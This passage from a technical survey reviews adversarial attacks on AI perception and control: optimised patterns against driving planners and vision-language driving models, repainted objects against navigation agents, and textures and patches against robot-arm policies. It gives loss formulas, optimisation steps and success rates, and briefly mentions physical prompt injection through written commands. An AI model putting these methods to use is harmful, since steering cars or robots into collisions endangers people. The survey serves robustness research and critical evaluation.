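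The optimised pattern's contribution is less clear. It stopped the car in five of ten runs, while an ordinary picture of the flower, split across two walking pedestrians, did so in three of ten and plain clothes in one of ten. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.65$). The difference was much clearer on still images, where YOLOv5, the model used to build the pattern, reported a stop sign for 32.57% of images with the pattern and 0.66% with the plain flower. The attack also needs accomplices who adjust their speed during the drive, so an attacker cannot simply place an object and leave.

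### One plan from recorded images

Some recent planners use a neural network to score a fixed list of candidate paths, then choose the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tests four such planners, whose lists range from 20 paths in DiffusionDrive to 16,384 in GTRS-Dense. None of the planners checks the chosen path for collisions. The paper's attack, DERAIL, optimises a pattern so that the planner gives higher scores to paths that speed straight ahead, swerve or brake suddenly.

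Bouzidi and colleagues ran it on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. The planner receives recorded camera images and produces one plan, and a simulator then moves the car along it for a few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM's original version as open-loop because the planner gets no new images and the other traffic doesn't react. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, uses the same term, though Bouzidi and colleagues describe the scoring as closed-loop. NAVSIM is in effect a still-image test, but a better one because it measures whether the plan would cause a crash as well as whether the output changed.

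The researchers pasted each pattern onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead, scaled to half the width and height of the vehicle's outline. They counted an attack as successful if the planner's overall driving score fell at all.

| Planner | Collisions, no pattern | Collisions, random pattern | Collisions, DERAIL pattern | "Success", random pattern | "Success", DERAIL pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
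| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

By that definition even random patterns succeed about half the time, so the collision rates are far more informative. DERAIL raised them about tenfold for DiffusionDrive but hardly at all for GTRS-DP. For DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that brought the car dangerously close to a collision also rose, from 4.9% to 22.8%. The figures probably favour the attacker, because Bouzidi and colleagues gave it access to each planner's weights, trained a separate pattern for each recorded drive, and tested each pattern on scenes from that same drive.

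A moving car would make a new plan moments later, from a slightly different view. It might correct the first plan or repeat the mistake, and NAVSIM can't show which. The ranking of planners also might not hold on the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports research at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across different designs. Running the same patterns in a closed-loop benchmark such as Bench2Drive, which is built on CARLA, would address both problems.

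### Vision-language models that recommend an action

Some studies use CARLA only to generate images and are not closed-loop. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put patterns on simulated trucks, took pictures from several viewpoints and ran object detectors on them. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) collected 6,000 CARLA images at set distances and angles to train a pattern against Dolphins, a model that describes a road scene and recommends what the driver should do.

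*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a driving test. It compared Dolphins with two other vision-language systems, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenes. In the first, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and a poster on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, a roadside billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right at 85 km/h, into a concrete barrier. The black-box attack used about 6,000 queries per pattern.

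The researchers took 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart, and counted how often each model recommended the attacker's action. The rates were 76.0% for Dolphins, 75.0% for LeapVAD and 73.5% for OmniDrive. Without the patterns, the models made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The study reports no control with an ordinary advertisement, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from optimising the pattern.

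Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they score recommendations and give no data on collisions or changes in the car's path. The results can't show whether the car would have hit the pedestrian, or whether control code like TCP's would have prevented the right turn.

The wrong recommendations came in long runs, with the longest averaging 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If each of ten frames had an independent 75% chance of error, the longest run would average about five. The researchers conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack. That seems likely for a simple vote, though they did not test one.

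Under attack, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. A test that checked only whether the model mentioned the pedestrian would have passed those frames.

OmniDrive had the lowest overall attack success rate of the three systems, but it was the most vulnerable between 10 and 25 metres from the crossing, where the car would have to commit to braking. At those distances, it gave wrong recommendations in 82% to 91% of frames.

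## Altered objects in indoor navigation and question answering

An agent searching a house may see an altered sofa from several sides and come back to it later, whereas a car passes an altered sign once. Researchers have attacked indoor agents in three kinds of task. In embodied question answering, the agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and explores until it can answer a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" In object-goal navigation, it must find an object of a given type, and in vision-and-language navigation, it follows written directions.

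### Repainting the objects behind an answer

Liu and colleagues attacked question answering in their 2020 study. Their main target was PACMAN, an agent with one module for navigating and another for answering. For each question, the attack takes the views $H$ that the agent saw on its way and works out how much each one contributed to the correct answer $y$. If $P(y \mid H)$ is the probability the agent gives that answer, the weight of view $t$ is

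$$w_t = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{n} \frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial P(y \mid H)}{\partial Z^n_{i,j}}\Big).$$

Here $Z^n$ is a feature map, a $u \times v$ grid of intermediate values that the network computes from the view. A large weight means that strengthening the features in that view would make the correct answer more likely.

The attack normalises the weights, keeps the three highest-weighted views and alters every object visible in them, usually no more than five or six. For the chessboard question, these included a sofa and a laptop, which help to identify a living room. The attack uses a differentiable renderer to calculate how each object's texture affects $P(y)$ in each chosen view. It takes the weighted sum of these effects and changes the texture to lower $P(y)$. It averages over five camera positions spread around a half-circle, one metre from the object. Colour values in the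 rendered image may change by at most 32 on a scale of 255.

The table shows results for PACMAN on routes of three lengths, along with results for two attacks designed for static 3D scenes, MeshAdv and a method by Zeng and colleagues. The distances come from a separate version of the attack that tries to make the agent stop early.

| Measure and attack | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
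| Correct answers, no attack | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| Correct answers, MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Correct answers, Zeng and colleagues | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
| Correct answers, Liu and colleagues | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |
| Final distance from target, no attack | 1.05 m | 2.43 m | 3.82 m |
| Final distance, MeshAdv | 1.06 m | 2.44 m | 3.90 m |
| Final distance, Zeng and colleagues | 1.07 m | 2.46 m | 3.88 m |
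| Final distance, Liu and colleagues | 1.06 m | 3.19 m | 5.58 m |

On the 50-step routes, PACMAN got 1.86 metres closer to the target without an attack, but only 0.10 metres closer under attack. On the 10-step routes, it started 1.15 metres away and hardly moved closer even without an attack. The large fall in accuracy on those routes therefore probably comes more from misreading nearby objects than from walking to the wrong place.

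### What the comparison with static attacks can show

In the table, the new method did more damage than two older ones, MeshAdv and Zeng and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues credit its use of the agent's past views, but the attacks differ in other ways too. In a review, Meloni and colleagues describe MeshAdv as an attack on an object's shape and Zeng and colleagues' method as one that works from a fixed view. Liu and colleagues do not report how they adapted either older method or how many objects each one altered.

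Their further tests suggest that these differences matter. On 30-step routes, PACMAN answered 27.14% of questions correctly when the attack altered shapes and 4.26% when it altered textures. People, by contrast, had more trouble with shapes, correctly identifying 32.7% of objects with altered shapes and 83.3% of those with altered textures. For questions about where something is or what is on it, accuracy was 28.51% when the attack altered a single object and 4.67% when it also altered surrounding objects. Using more past views strengthened the attack on navigation but made less difference to the attack on answers.

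A fairer test would alter the same objects with the same method and vary only the weights on the views. Without such a test, the gap between 16.07% and 6.17% can't be attributed to the agent's movement. The attack was only slightly more effective on longer routes, removing 88% of PACMAN's correct answers at 10 steps and 91% at 50.

Another agent, NAV-React, navigates without memory. Textures built against PACMAN still cut its accuracy on 10-step routes from 48.19% to 8.26% and eliminated its progress towards the target on 50-step routes. So the attack on navigation does not depend on corrupting a memory of earlier views.

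Some of the damage may also reflect a general weakness to strange textures. In a test related to their work on defences, Liu and colleagues covered objects in random noise, and PACMAN's accuracy on 10-step routes fell to 22.14%, compared with 5.67% under the optimised attack. The noise had a standard deviation about three times the largest change the attack could make, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much difference optimisation alone made.

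### New questions, starting points and renderers

An attacker who repaints a table cannot know what someone will later ask the robot, or where the robot will be. Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack still works when the question or starting point changes, using 99 questions in five houses. With the original question and starting point, the attack reduced accuracy on 10-step routes from 51.42% to 6.05%. With the same altered objects, accuracy was 10.17% for a different question about the same object, and 8.19% for the original question from a new starting point. The new starting points were 2.47 metres from the old ones on average, and 45% were in a different room. This is good evidence that the textures work on routes other than the one used to make them, though the attacker still had to guess which object the question would be about.

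The attack weakened more when Liu and colleagues saved the altered houses and ran the agents again in the dataset's original renderer, which is not differentiable. It still lowered accuracy. They suggest that compressing the textures as JPGs removed some of the pattern, and that small differences in rendering weakened what was left.

Meloni and colleagues measured such a loss by moving textures from PyTorch3D, their simple renderer, to Unity. Their tests used two image classifiers and ten household objects, each seen from 60 angles, and involved no moving agent. At the largest permitted change, the textures removed 98% of MobileNetV2's correct answers in PyTorch3D and 64% in Unity. For InceptionV3, the figures were 99% and 38%. When the permitted change was a tenth as large, the Unity figures were only five and seven percentage points lower, so a stronger pattern did little to make up for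 the change of renderer.

### A patch on the object the robot is looking for

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) argued that repainting whole objects is costly and conspicuous, so they stuck a partly transparent patch on the target object instead. They attacked an object-goal agent in Habitat that uses the Mask R-CNN detector to recognise its target.

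To make the patch, they placed virtual cameras in circles around the object and kept the views in which the detector found it. If $V$ is that set of views, $P$ the patch, $R$ the renderer and $f$ the detector, the attack solves

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \in V}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(R(P, v)), y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the detector's error. It optimises the colours first and the opacity of each point afterwards, because doing both at once tended to produce conspicuous patches.

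The detector missed an unaltered television monitor in 19.01% of views. A patch with a texture optimised from one view raised this to 74.38%, and one optimised from 20 views raised it to 89.26%. Adjusting the patch's opacity as well raised it to 98.35%. The study describes a test on 100 new views, but these percentages match whole numbers of views out of 121, so they may include the views used to make the patch.

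The researchers then let the agent search for six kinds of object. They used Liu and colleagues' method, labelled "repainted" in the table, for comparison.

| Target | Found, unaltered | Found, repainted | Found, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV monitor | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.33% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.57% |
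| Toilet | 81.25% | 75% | 56.25% |

The patch lowered the average success rate by 22.39 percentage points, from 94.85% to 72.46%. The study reports 100 rollouts for each object, but 100 rollouts can't produce a rate of 93.75%. That figure fits 15 successes in 16. If there were only 16 rollouts for the toilet, chance could easily explain the drop in its successes from 13 to 9 (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.25$).

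Still images overstate the risk for the monitor, the most useful case for comparing them with rollouts. The repainted monitor escaped detection in 85.12% of views, yet the agent found it in every rollout. The patch worked in 98.35% of views, but the agent still found the monitor in 60% of rollouts.

Repeated looks can explain this. For a robot arm that one error can ruin, every further decision gives the attacker another chance. A searching agent may need only one correct detection, so every further look helps the agent. If the detector misses the object in a share $m$ of views and the agent gets $n$ independent looks, it finds the object with probability

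$$1 - m^n.$$

With 55 looks, this gives 60% for the patch and over 99.9% for the repainted monitor. The number 55 is chosen to fit the patch result, and real misses are not independent, but the calculation shows how a 13-point difference on still images could decide whether the attack works. The agent's routes also fit this account. When it found the patched monitor, its path was on average about 25% as efficient as the shortest one, compared with 63% for the clean monitor.

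Chen and colleagues made the patch and tested it on still images in Mitsuba 3, but the agent navigated in Habitat, whose renderer doesn't support transparent materials. The patch therefore looked more opaque to the agent than it did in the still images, and the navigation results can't show whether optimising the opacity helped. Running the detector on recorded Habitat frames would separate the effect of the renderer from that of movement.

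### Diverting an agent that follows directions

In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to send the agent to a place the attacker chose, which neither of the previous two attacks did. The agent they attacked, HAMT, moves between fixed points in scanned houses and sees a full panorama at each. The attacker has white-box access to HAMT and repaints one large object, such as a sofa or a cabinet, without knowing the directions the agent will receive.

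The attack collects routes that pass the object and chooses a false destination at least three metres from the correct one. It then adjusts the object's texture to make each move towards the false destination more likely, given the directions and everything the agent has seen. It optimises the texture for the panorama beside the object and the next two along the false route, since the object may still be visible in those too.

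In tests with new directions, a texture designed to stop the agent did so in 75.98% of cases, compared with 0.98% for the unaltered object. Leading the agent to the false destination was much harder. It arrived there in 21.61% of cases with the attack and 3.66% without it, but the share of rollouts in which it reached the correct destination fell from 82.42% to 53.85%. Testing only one decision would therefore have overstated how well the attacker could steer the agent, and counting only arrivals at the false destination would have missed many of the failures.

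Yang and colleagues also ran the controlled comparison that the 2020 study lacks, changing only the number of panoramas used to optimise the texture. With one panorama, the agent reached the false destination in 4.08% of cases, about the same as with no attack. The rate rose to 12.25% with two panoramas and 19.05% with three. So a pattern made for a single view can seem nearly harmless to a moving agent even when a better-designed one is not. This supports testing with attacks built for movement, but it doesn't show that still-image scores are always too low.

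The rates apply only to agents that reach the object, because the researchers moved HAMT along the correct route to that point before letting it choose. They also didn't test a random texture on the same objects. On a second dataset with longer routes, the stopping attack worked in only 25.20% of cases, compared with 14.17% for unaltered objects. Yang and colleagues suspect that HAMT had learned that routes were long, which made it less likely to stop so soon.

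### Newer attacks and newer agents

Most of the navigation attacks from 2025 and 2026 change something other than an object's surface. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, alter the lighting of a room. They argue that robots rarely encounter the odd textures used in earlier tests, so failures caused by those textures have little practical relevance. This objection is fair for tests of everyday reliability, but an attacker can put an odd texture in a room on purpose.

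*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds the same noise to every camera image, which an attacker who only places objects couldn't do. Without access to the model's parameters, the attack made 49.70% of HAMT's otherwise successful rollouts fail. The method is also relevant to still-image scores, because it needs a separate measure for noise that makes a wrong move more likely but doesn't change the route. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark covering seven navigation methods, also corrupts camera images, along with depth readings and instructions.

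In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) place objects in the scene that carry written commands instead of optimised textures. They report attack success rates of 70% to 98% across Habitat and a simulated city. They define success by the model's output, so these rates don't measure how often completed walks ended in the wrong place.

Ordinary redecoration can also do as much harm as an attack. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested navigation agents in houses whose layout stayed the same while their appearance changed. Clutter made almost no difference, but after cumulative changes to the lighting, sky, objects and surfaces, success rates ranged from 25% for the weakest type of agent to 83% for the strongest. One agent succeeded in 94% of rollouts in its training house but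 only 29% after the changes. A study that compares an optimised sofa only with the original could therefore mistake the effect of unfamiliar furniture for the effect of the attack.

The agents in the 2020 and 2024 studies are now well behind the best available. PACMAN answered about half of its questions correctly on the shortest routes. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon explored scanned buildings in Habitat and answered 84.5% of a different set of questions. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models a single camera and four basic actions. Claude Fable 5.1 followed written directions successfully in 83% of rollouts, compared with 94% for a human tester.

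These models decide when to take another picture, and can turn back if something looks wrong. That might help them recover from a misleading view, or lead them to spend longer looking at the altered object. An attacker can't read the parameters of the leading commercial models, so would have to rely on attacks that transfer from other models. Neither study included an attack, so the main evidence on optimised objects indoors comes from tests of PACMAN, HAMT and the Mask R-CNN agent.

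## Altered objects handled by robot arms

A robot arm has to bring its gripper to the object it handles, so an object with an altered surface is usually in view when the task succeeds or fails. But the first attacks on VLA models pasted flat patches into the camera image rather than altering objects.

### Flat patches in the camera image

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, optimised such patches against OpenVLA in LIBERO. Neighbouring values, or bins, in OpenVLA's output differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that merely changes the chosen bin may hardly move the arm. One of the study's attacks, UADA, therefore aims for the far end of the range. If $p_b$ is the probability the model gives to bin $b$, and $y_b$ is the bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1, UADA minimises

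$$\Big(\sum_b p_b\,y_b - y_{adv}\Big)^2,$$

where $y_{adv}$ is the end of the scale furthest from the correct action.

Without a patch, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of rollouts on average across the four LIBERO suites. It failed 28.3% with a patch of random noise and 100% with a UADA patch aimed at all three directions of movement. It failed 99.5% with a simpler patch that only made the correct bins less likely.

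The researchers also measured how far each patch moved the predicted actions on recorded data, as a share of the largest possible deviation. The simpler patch scored only 11.4%, yet nearly every rollout with it failed. A third attack, which tried to turn the gripper away from its correct direction, scored higher (14.5%) but caused fewer failures (89.7%). These scores are average deviations, not shares of images, but they still support the claim that tests on recorded frames can understate the risk.

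Wang and colleagues pasted each patch where it covered neither the robot nor the objects. The gripper therefore never hid the patch, but an attacker who places real objects could not count on this. The study includes a smaller physical trial. Some of the optimised patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although the optimisation was not designed to produce this resemblance.

### A patch that imitates the arm

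Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based the attack in *VLA-Hijack* on this resemblance. They argue that a VLA model has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. If so, a patch that resembles an arm might mislead many models, even if those models represent actions in different ways.

Their attack weakens the signs of the real arm and adds signs of a false one. Let $z_i$ and $z'_i$ be the features that the model's vision encoder computes for region $i$ of the clean and patched images. The attack minimises

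$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \cos(z'_i, z_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

with larger weights $w_i$ where the encoder's attention is strongest, which includes the arm. At the same time, it makes the patch's features resemble those of words such as "robot" and "claw", alternating with those of the real arm. The patch covers 5% of the image.

The researchers built a patch using the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO-Spatial, then tested it on that model and 11 others. The 12 models are OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each fine-tuned separately on the four suites. The table shows the average task failure rate of the 11 models not used to build the patch, with 500 rollouts per model.

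| Models | No patch | Picture of a robot arm | UADA patch | VLA-Hijack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (other three) | 28.7% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA (four) | 5.1% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA (four) | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |
| All eleven | 12.7% | 19.6% | 37.5% | 61.6% |

The overall average of 61.6% is not representative of any of the three families. UniVLA's results also varied, from 25.2% on LIBERO-Goal to 100% on LIBERO-Object. CronusVLA processes several frames together, but Fu and colleagues did not test whether that explains its resistance. OpenVLA seems unusually sensitive to anything that looks like an arm. An ordinary picture of an arm raised the LIBERO-Spatial model's failure rate from 16.0% to 66.2%.

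A patch made from real-world robot images with the general OpenVLA model did about as well, causing an average failure rate of 63.7% across all 12 simulated models. For a UADA patch made the same way, Fu and colleagues measured an average failure rate of only 36% on the four OpenVLA models, while Wang and colleagues had reported 100% for what appears to be the same test. Different patch positions or lengths of optimisation might explain the gap, but a gap this large makes a single team's figure for an attack unreliable.

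### Painting an object with two renderers

Chen and colleagues moved the attack from the image to the object itself in *Tex3D*. The differentiable renderer they use alongside MuJoCo is Nvdiffrast.

MuJoCo runs the rollout as usual and draws the full scene, $x_t^{bg}$. It also supplies a mask, $m_t$, which is 1 where a pixel shows the target object and 0 elsewhere. Nvdiffrast draws only the object, with its current colours $c$, as a second image, $x_t^{fg}(c)$.

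The two images have to line up. MuJoCo therefore passes on the object's position, the camera settings and the lighting at every step. Nvdiffrast places each corner point $v$ of the object's surface mesh at

$$P_t\,V_t\,M_t\,v,$$

where $M_t$ puts the point in the scene, $V_t$ converts its position to the camera's viewpoint and $P_t$ projects it towards the image. The method then pastes the drawn object into the scene:

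$$O_t(c) = m_t \odot x_t^{fg}(c) + (1-m_t)\odot x_t^{bg},$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The policy receives $O_t(c)$ and outputs an action. Every calculation between the colours and the action is now differentiable, so the attacker can work out how to change each colour to alter the action more.

Some frames matter more than others, because an error while the gripper is closing on a bowl does more harm than one while it waits. To find the important frames, the method passes each image through a pretrained encoder to get a list of features $f_t$. It measures how fast the features change, and how abruptly that speed changes:

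$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\rVert_2, \qquad \alpha_t = |v_t - v_{t-1}|.$$

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and takes the larger as the frame's score $s_t$. The weight of the frame is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s_{t'}/\tau}},$$

and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer frames. In one sample rollout, the study gives the grasp a weight of 0.90 and the start and end 0.20 each. The five weights it lists add up to 1.99, although the formula makes all the weights in a rollout sum to 1, so they are probably the scores $s_t$.

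Finally, the method optimises the colours. If $a^*_{t,m}$ is the action the policy would take with the clean object, seen at time $t$ from sampled view $m$, the untargeted attack solves

$$\max_c \sum_t w_t\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \pi(O_{t,m}(c),\ell)-a^*_{t,m}\big\rVert_2 .$$

The method assigns a colour to each vertex of the mesh and blends between them, which gives smoother patterns that should transfer better. It also applies expectation over transformations, randomly varying pose, distance, brightness and blur.

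Alignment made the attack much more effective. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 88.1% with the full method, 76.8% without matched lighting and 65.8% without matched geometry. Replacing the method's frame weighting with equal weights lowered the rate to 82.1%. Rendering the whole scene in Nvdiffrast made the attack slightly weaker and took more than three times as long per step.

### What the textures did to four policies

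The table gives task failure rates for the untargeted attack, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. "Single frame" is a texture optimised on one image. "Smooth colours" uses the colour-blending method without the part that accounts for time.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Single frame | Smooth colours | Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 68.3% | 76.0% |
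| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 57.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 69.3% |

The single-frame texture accounts for 70% of the increase in OpenVLA's failures and 64% of the increase in π0.5's, but in Yang and colleagues' navigation study, a texture optimised for one panorama had almost no effect. This is probably because a fixed camera above a table sees the object from similar directions for much of a rollout, while a navigating agent moves around it. Optimising over time still helped the robot-arm attack, adding 12.6 percentage points to the smooth-colour version for OpenVLA and 18.1 for π0.5.

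These columns compare ways of building a texture, all of which Chen and colleagues scored on rollouts. They don't report the share of images on which each texture changed the action, so their results can't show whether a still-image test would have understated the risk.

Painting the object green, red, yellow or blue raised OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial only from 15.6% to between 18.8% and 24.4%, while the optimised texture raised it to 95.8%. The researchers also tested whether pasting a clean object into the scene confused OpenVLA, and failure rates rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. However, this test doesn't measure how much of an optimised pattern survives a change of renderer, which was the problem Meloni and colleagues found in Unity.

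The targeted version caused slightly more failures, with failure rates of 90.5% for OpenVLA and 71.2% for π0.5. The attacked actions were close to the ones the attacker intended, with average differences of 0.018 and 0.037. But the study doesn't report how often the gripper reached the place the attacker chose.

### One texture for ten tasks

According to Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, Tex3D needs a separate texture for each task. Their own method makes one texture serve all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite. If $\theta$ is the texture, $\tilde I(\theta)$ the image with the repainted object and $a^*$ the action the attacker wants, it solves

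$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{frame}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(\tilde I(\theta),\ell),\,a^*)\big],$$

where $F$ is the policy, $\ell$ the instruction and $\mathcal{L}$ the distance from the wanted action. In the main tests, $a^*$ moves the gripper upwards. The method also uses two renderers, but first adjusts the second one's lighting and materials until clean objects match the simulator's images.

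Dai and colleagues painted either the plate or the bowl in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal, and ran 100 rollouts for each setting. Average success across both policies fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. The table shows average failure rates for each policy, with controls.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scene | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Original texture, redrawn | 22.0% | 2.5% |
| Noise texture | 34.5% | 3.3% |
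| Texture optimised on the other policy | 54.3% | 5.5% |
| Texture optimised on this policy | 58.8% | 44.5% |

For π0.5, the optimised pattern clearly caused the failures, because noise had almost no effect. The role of optimisation is less clear for OpenVLA. When Dai and colleagues replaced a bowl's texture with noise, OpenVLA failed in 47% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, compared with 23% for the redrawn original. Chen and colleagues instead added noise to the object's existing texture, and failures on the same suite rose by only nine points. The share of OpenVLA's failures attributed to optimisation therefore depends on how strong the noise control is.

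The study also separated the texture's effect at each step from its effect on the task. At every decision, the researchers computed two actions from the same simulator state, one with the altered object and one without, and carried out only the first. They counted a decision as shifted if the texture raised the upward command by at least 0.01.

On LIBERO-Spatial, a plate texture optimised on OpenVLA shifted 52.2% of π0.5's decisions, but π0.5 still completed 92% of rollouts. A plate texture optimised on π0.5 shifted 61.0% of decisions, and π0.5 completed only 33% of rollouts. The percentages of shifted decisions are close because they don't measure the size of the shifts, which were about three times as large on average for the second texture. Counting only altered actions would have greatly overstated the danger of the first texture and missed most of the difference between the two.

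The direction of the error may matter too. When the researchers used a texture intended to cause downward movement instead, π0.5 succeeded in 91% of rollouts. The gripper has to descend to reach the plate, so a downward error often moves it in the direction the task requires. But the downward texture changed the robot's actions less, so direction may be only part of the explanation.

OpenVLA succeeded only 25% of the time with the altered bowl on LIBERO-Spatial, even though the bowl's texture moved its actions slightly downwards on average, contrary to the attacker's aim.

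### Textures optimised on the robot's own movements

A wrist-mounted camera adds another difficulty, because the altered object can drop out of view when the arm moves. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated gripper in ManiSkill3. The policy was a small image network trained by trial and error to reach a soup can, not a VLA model. The attacker painted a mustard bottle elsewhere in the scene.

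Their attack draws the gripper towards the bottle, which also keeps the bottle in the picture. Let $p_{next}$ be the position the gripper would reach after its next action, $p_{adv}$ the position of the bottle, $u$ the direction the gripper would point in and $d$ the direction from $p_{next}$ to the bottle. The main part of the loss is

$$1-\cos(u,d) + 0.1\,\lVert p_{adv}-p_{next}\rVert_2 .$$

A smaller term shifts the network's attention from the can to the bottle.

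At each round, the method runs the policy for ten steps in four scenes with the current texture. It collects the views that come up, averages the gradient $g_k$ of the loss over them, and updates the texture $T_k$:

$$T_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}\!\Big(T_k - \eta\,\frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert_2},\;0,\;1\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and "clip" keeps the colours in range. It does this 10,000 times. The texture is thus optimised for views that the attacked robot actually reaches, which frames recorded from clean rollouts may not include. But Lee and colleagues report no version trained on fixed views, so the benefit of using the robot's own movements is unknown.

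Training the texture on distant views first and close ones later caused 81.8% of rollouts to fail, compared with 75.4% for a random order and 69.4% for the reverse. Only coarse patterns are visible from far away, so the texture can gain fine detail later without losing its overall design.

Drawing the gripper towards the bottle was essential to the attack. A texture optimised only to change the robot's actions made 15.2% of rollouts fail, and the gripper almost never went to the bottle. Lee and colleagues explain that the policy recovered once the bottle left the picture. The robot's own movement could therefore end the weaker attack, whereas drawing the gripper towards the bottle kept the texture in view.

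The average error per action can be a misleading measure of an attack's effect. When the gripper started 25 to 36 centimetres from the bottle, the full attack caused an average movement error of 0.53 per action and made 65.6% of rollouts fail. At starting distances of 69 to 80 centimetres, the error was smaller, at 0.35, but 97.6% of rollouts failed. A longer approach gives small errors more time to add up. The distant starts were probably also harder in themselves, since 34.4% of those rollouts failed even with the weak texture.

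### Flat patches compared with painted objects

Chen and colleagues compared their textures with the flat patches from 2024. The patches made every rollout fail when nothing was moved, but the failure rate fell to 67.4% when the researchers changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. With Tex3D, the failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% when they varied the camera angle or the object's rotation or position. The two attacks also differ in what they optimise and how they use the scene, so the drop can't all be due to the patches being flat.

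For a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues optimised a patch on the top of a thin block with the same renderer, loss and training as the bottle. At viewing angles within ten degrees of face-on, the patch drew the gripper towards it in 73.0% of rollouts, and the bottle did so in 78.0%. Between 70 and 90 degrees, the rates were 10.6% and 34.2%. Flatness therefore weakens an attack from the side, but the well-optimised patch still made 60.6% of rollouts fail when averaged over all angles, compared with 69.2% for the bottle.

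*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the position of a patch matters. The researchers put a 25-centimetre square patch on the surface beneath an object the robot had to pick up. During the test, the simulator drew the patch as part of the scene, so it looked smaller from farther away and was hidden when the gripper was in front of it. They optimised the patch on FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change, and then used it unchanged on other policies. *RefCloth* (2026), a study of patterned tablecloths, takes a similar approach.

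π0 failed in an average of 7% of rollouts with no patch, 24% with a random patch under the object and 76% with an optimised one there. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 4%, 13% and 51%. When Liu and colleagues moved the same optimised patch to three other places on the table, π0 failed in 23% to 50% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 14% to 25%. Moving the patch away from the object thus removed much of its effect, and in some places the models failed about as often as they did with the random patch.

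The attacker could also choose which part of a task to disrupt. In six tasks that required moving two objects, the researchers placed the patch under the second one. Across five policies, only 3.3% of rollouts succeeded, and in 87% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The researchers list no random patch for this test, so any bright square in the same place may have caused some of the effect.

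### From one fine-tuned model to other robots

In most of these tests, the attacker had white-box access to the exact fine-tuned model that controlled the arm. A company that fine-tunes π0.5 on its own data can keep the resulting model private, so the risk to its robots depends on whether attacks developed on other models also work on that one.

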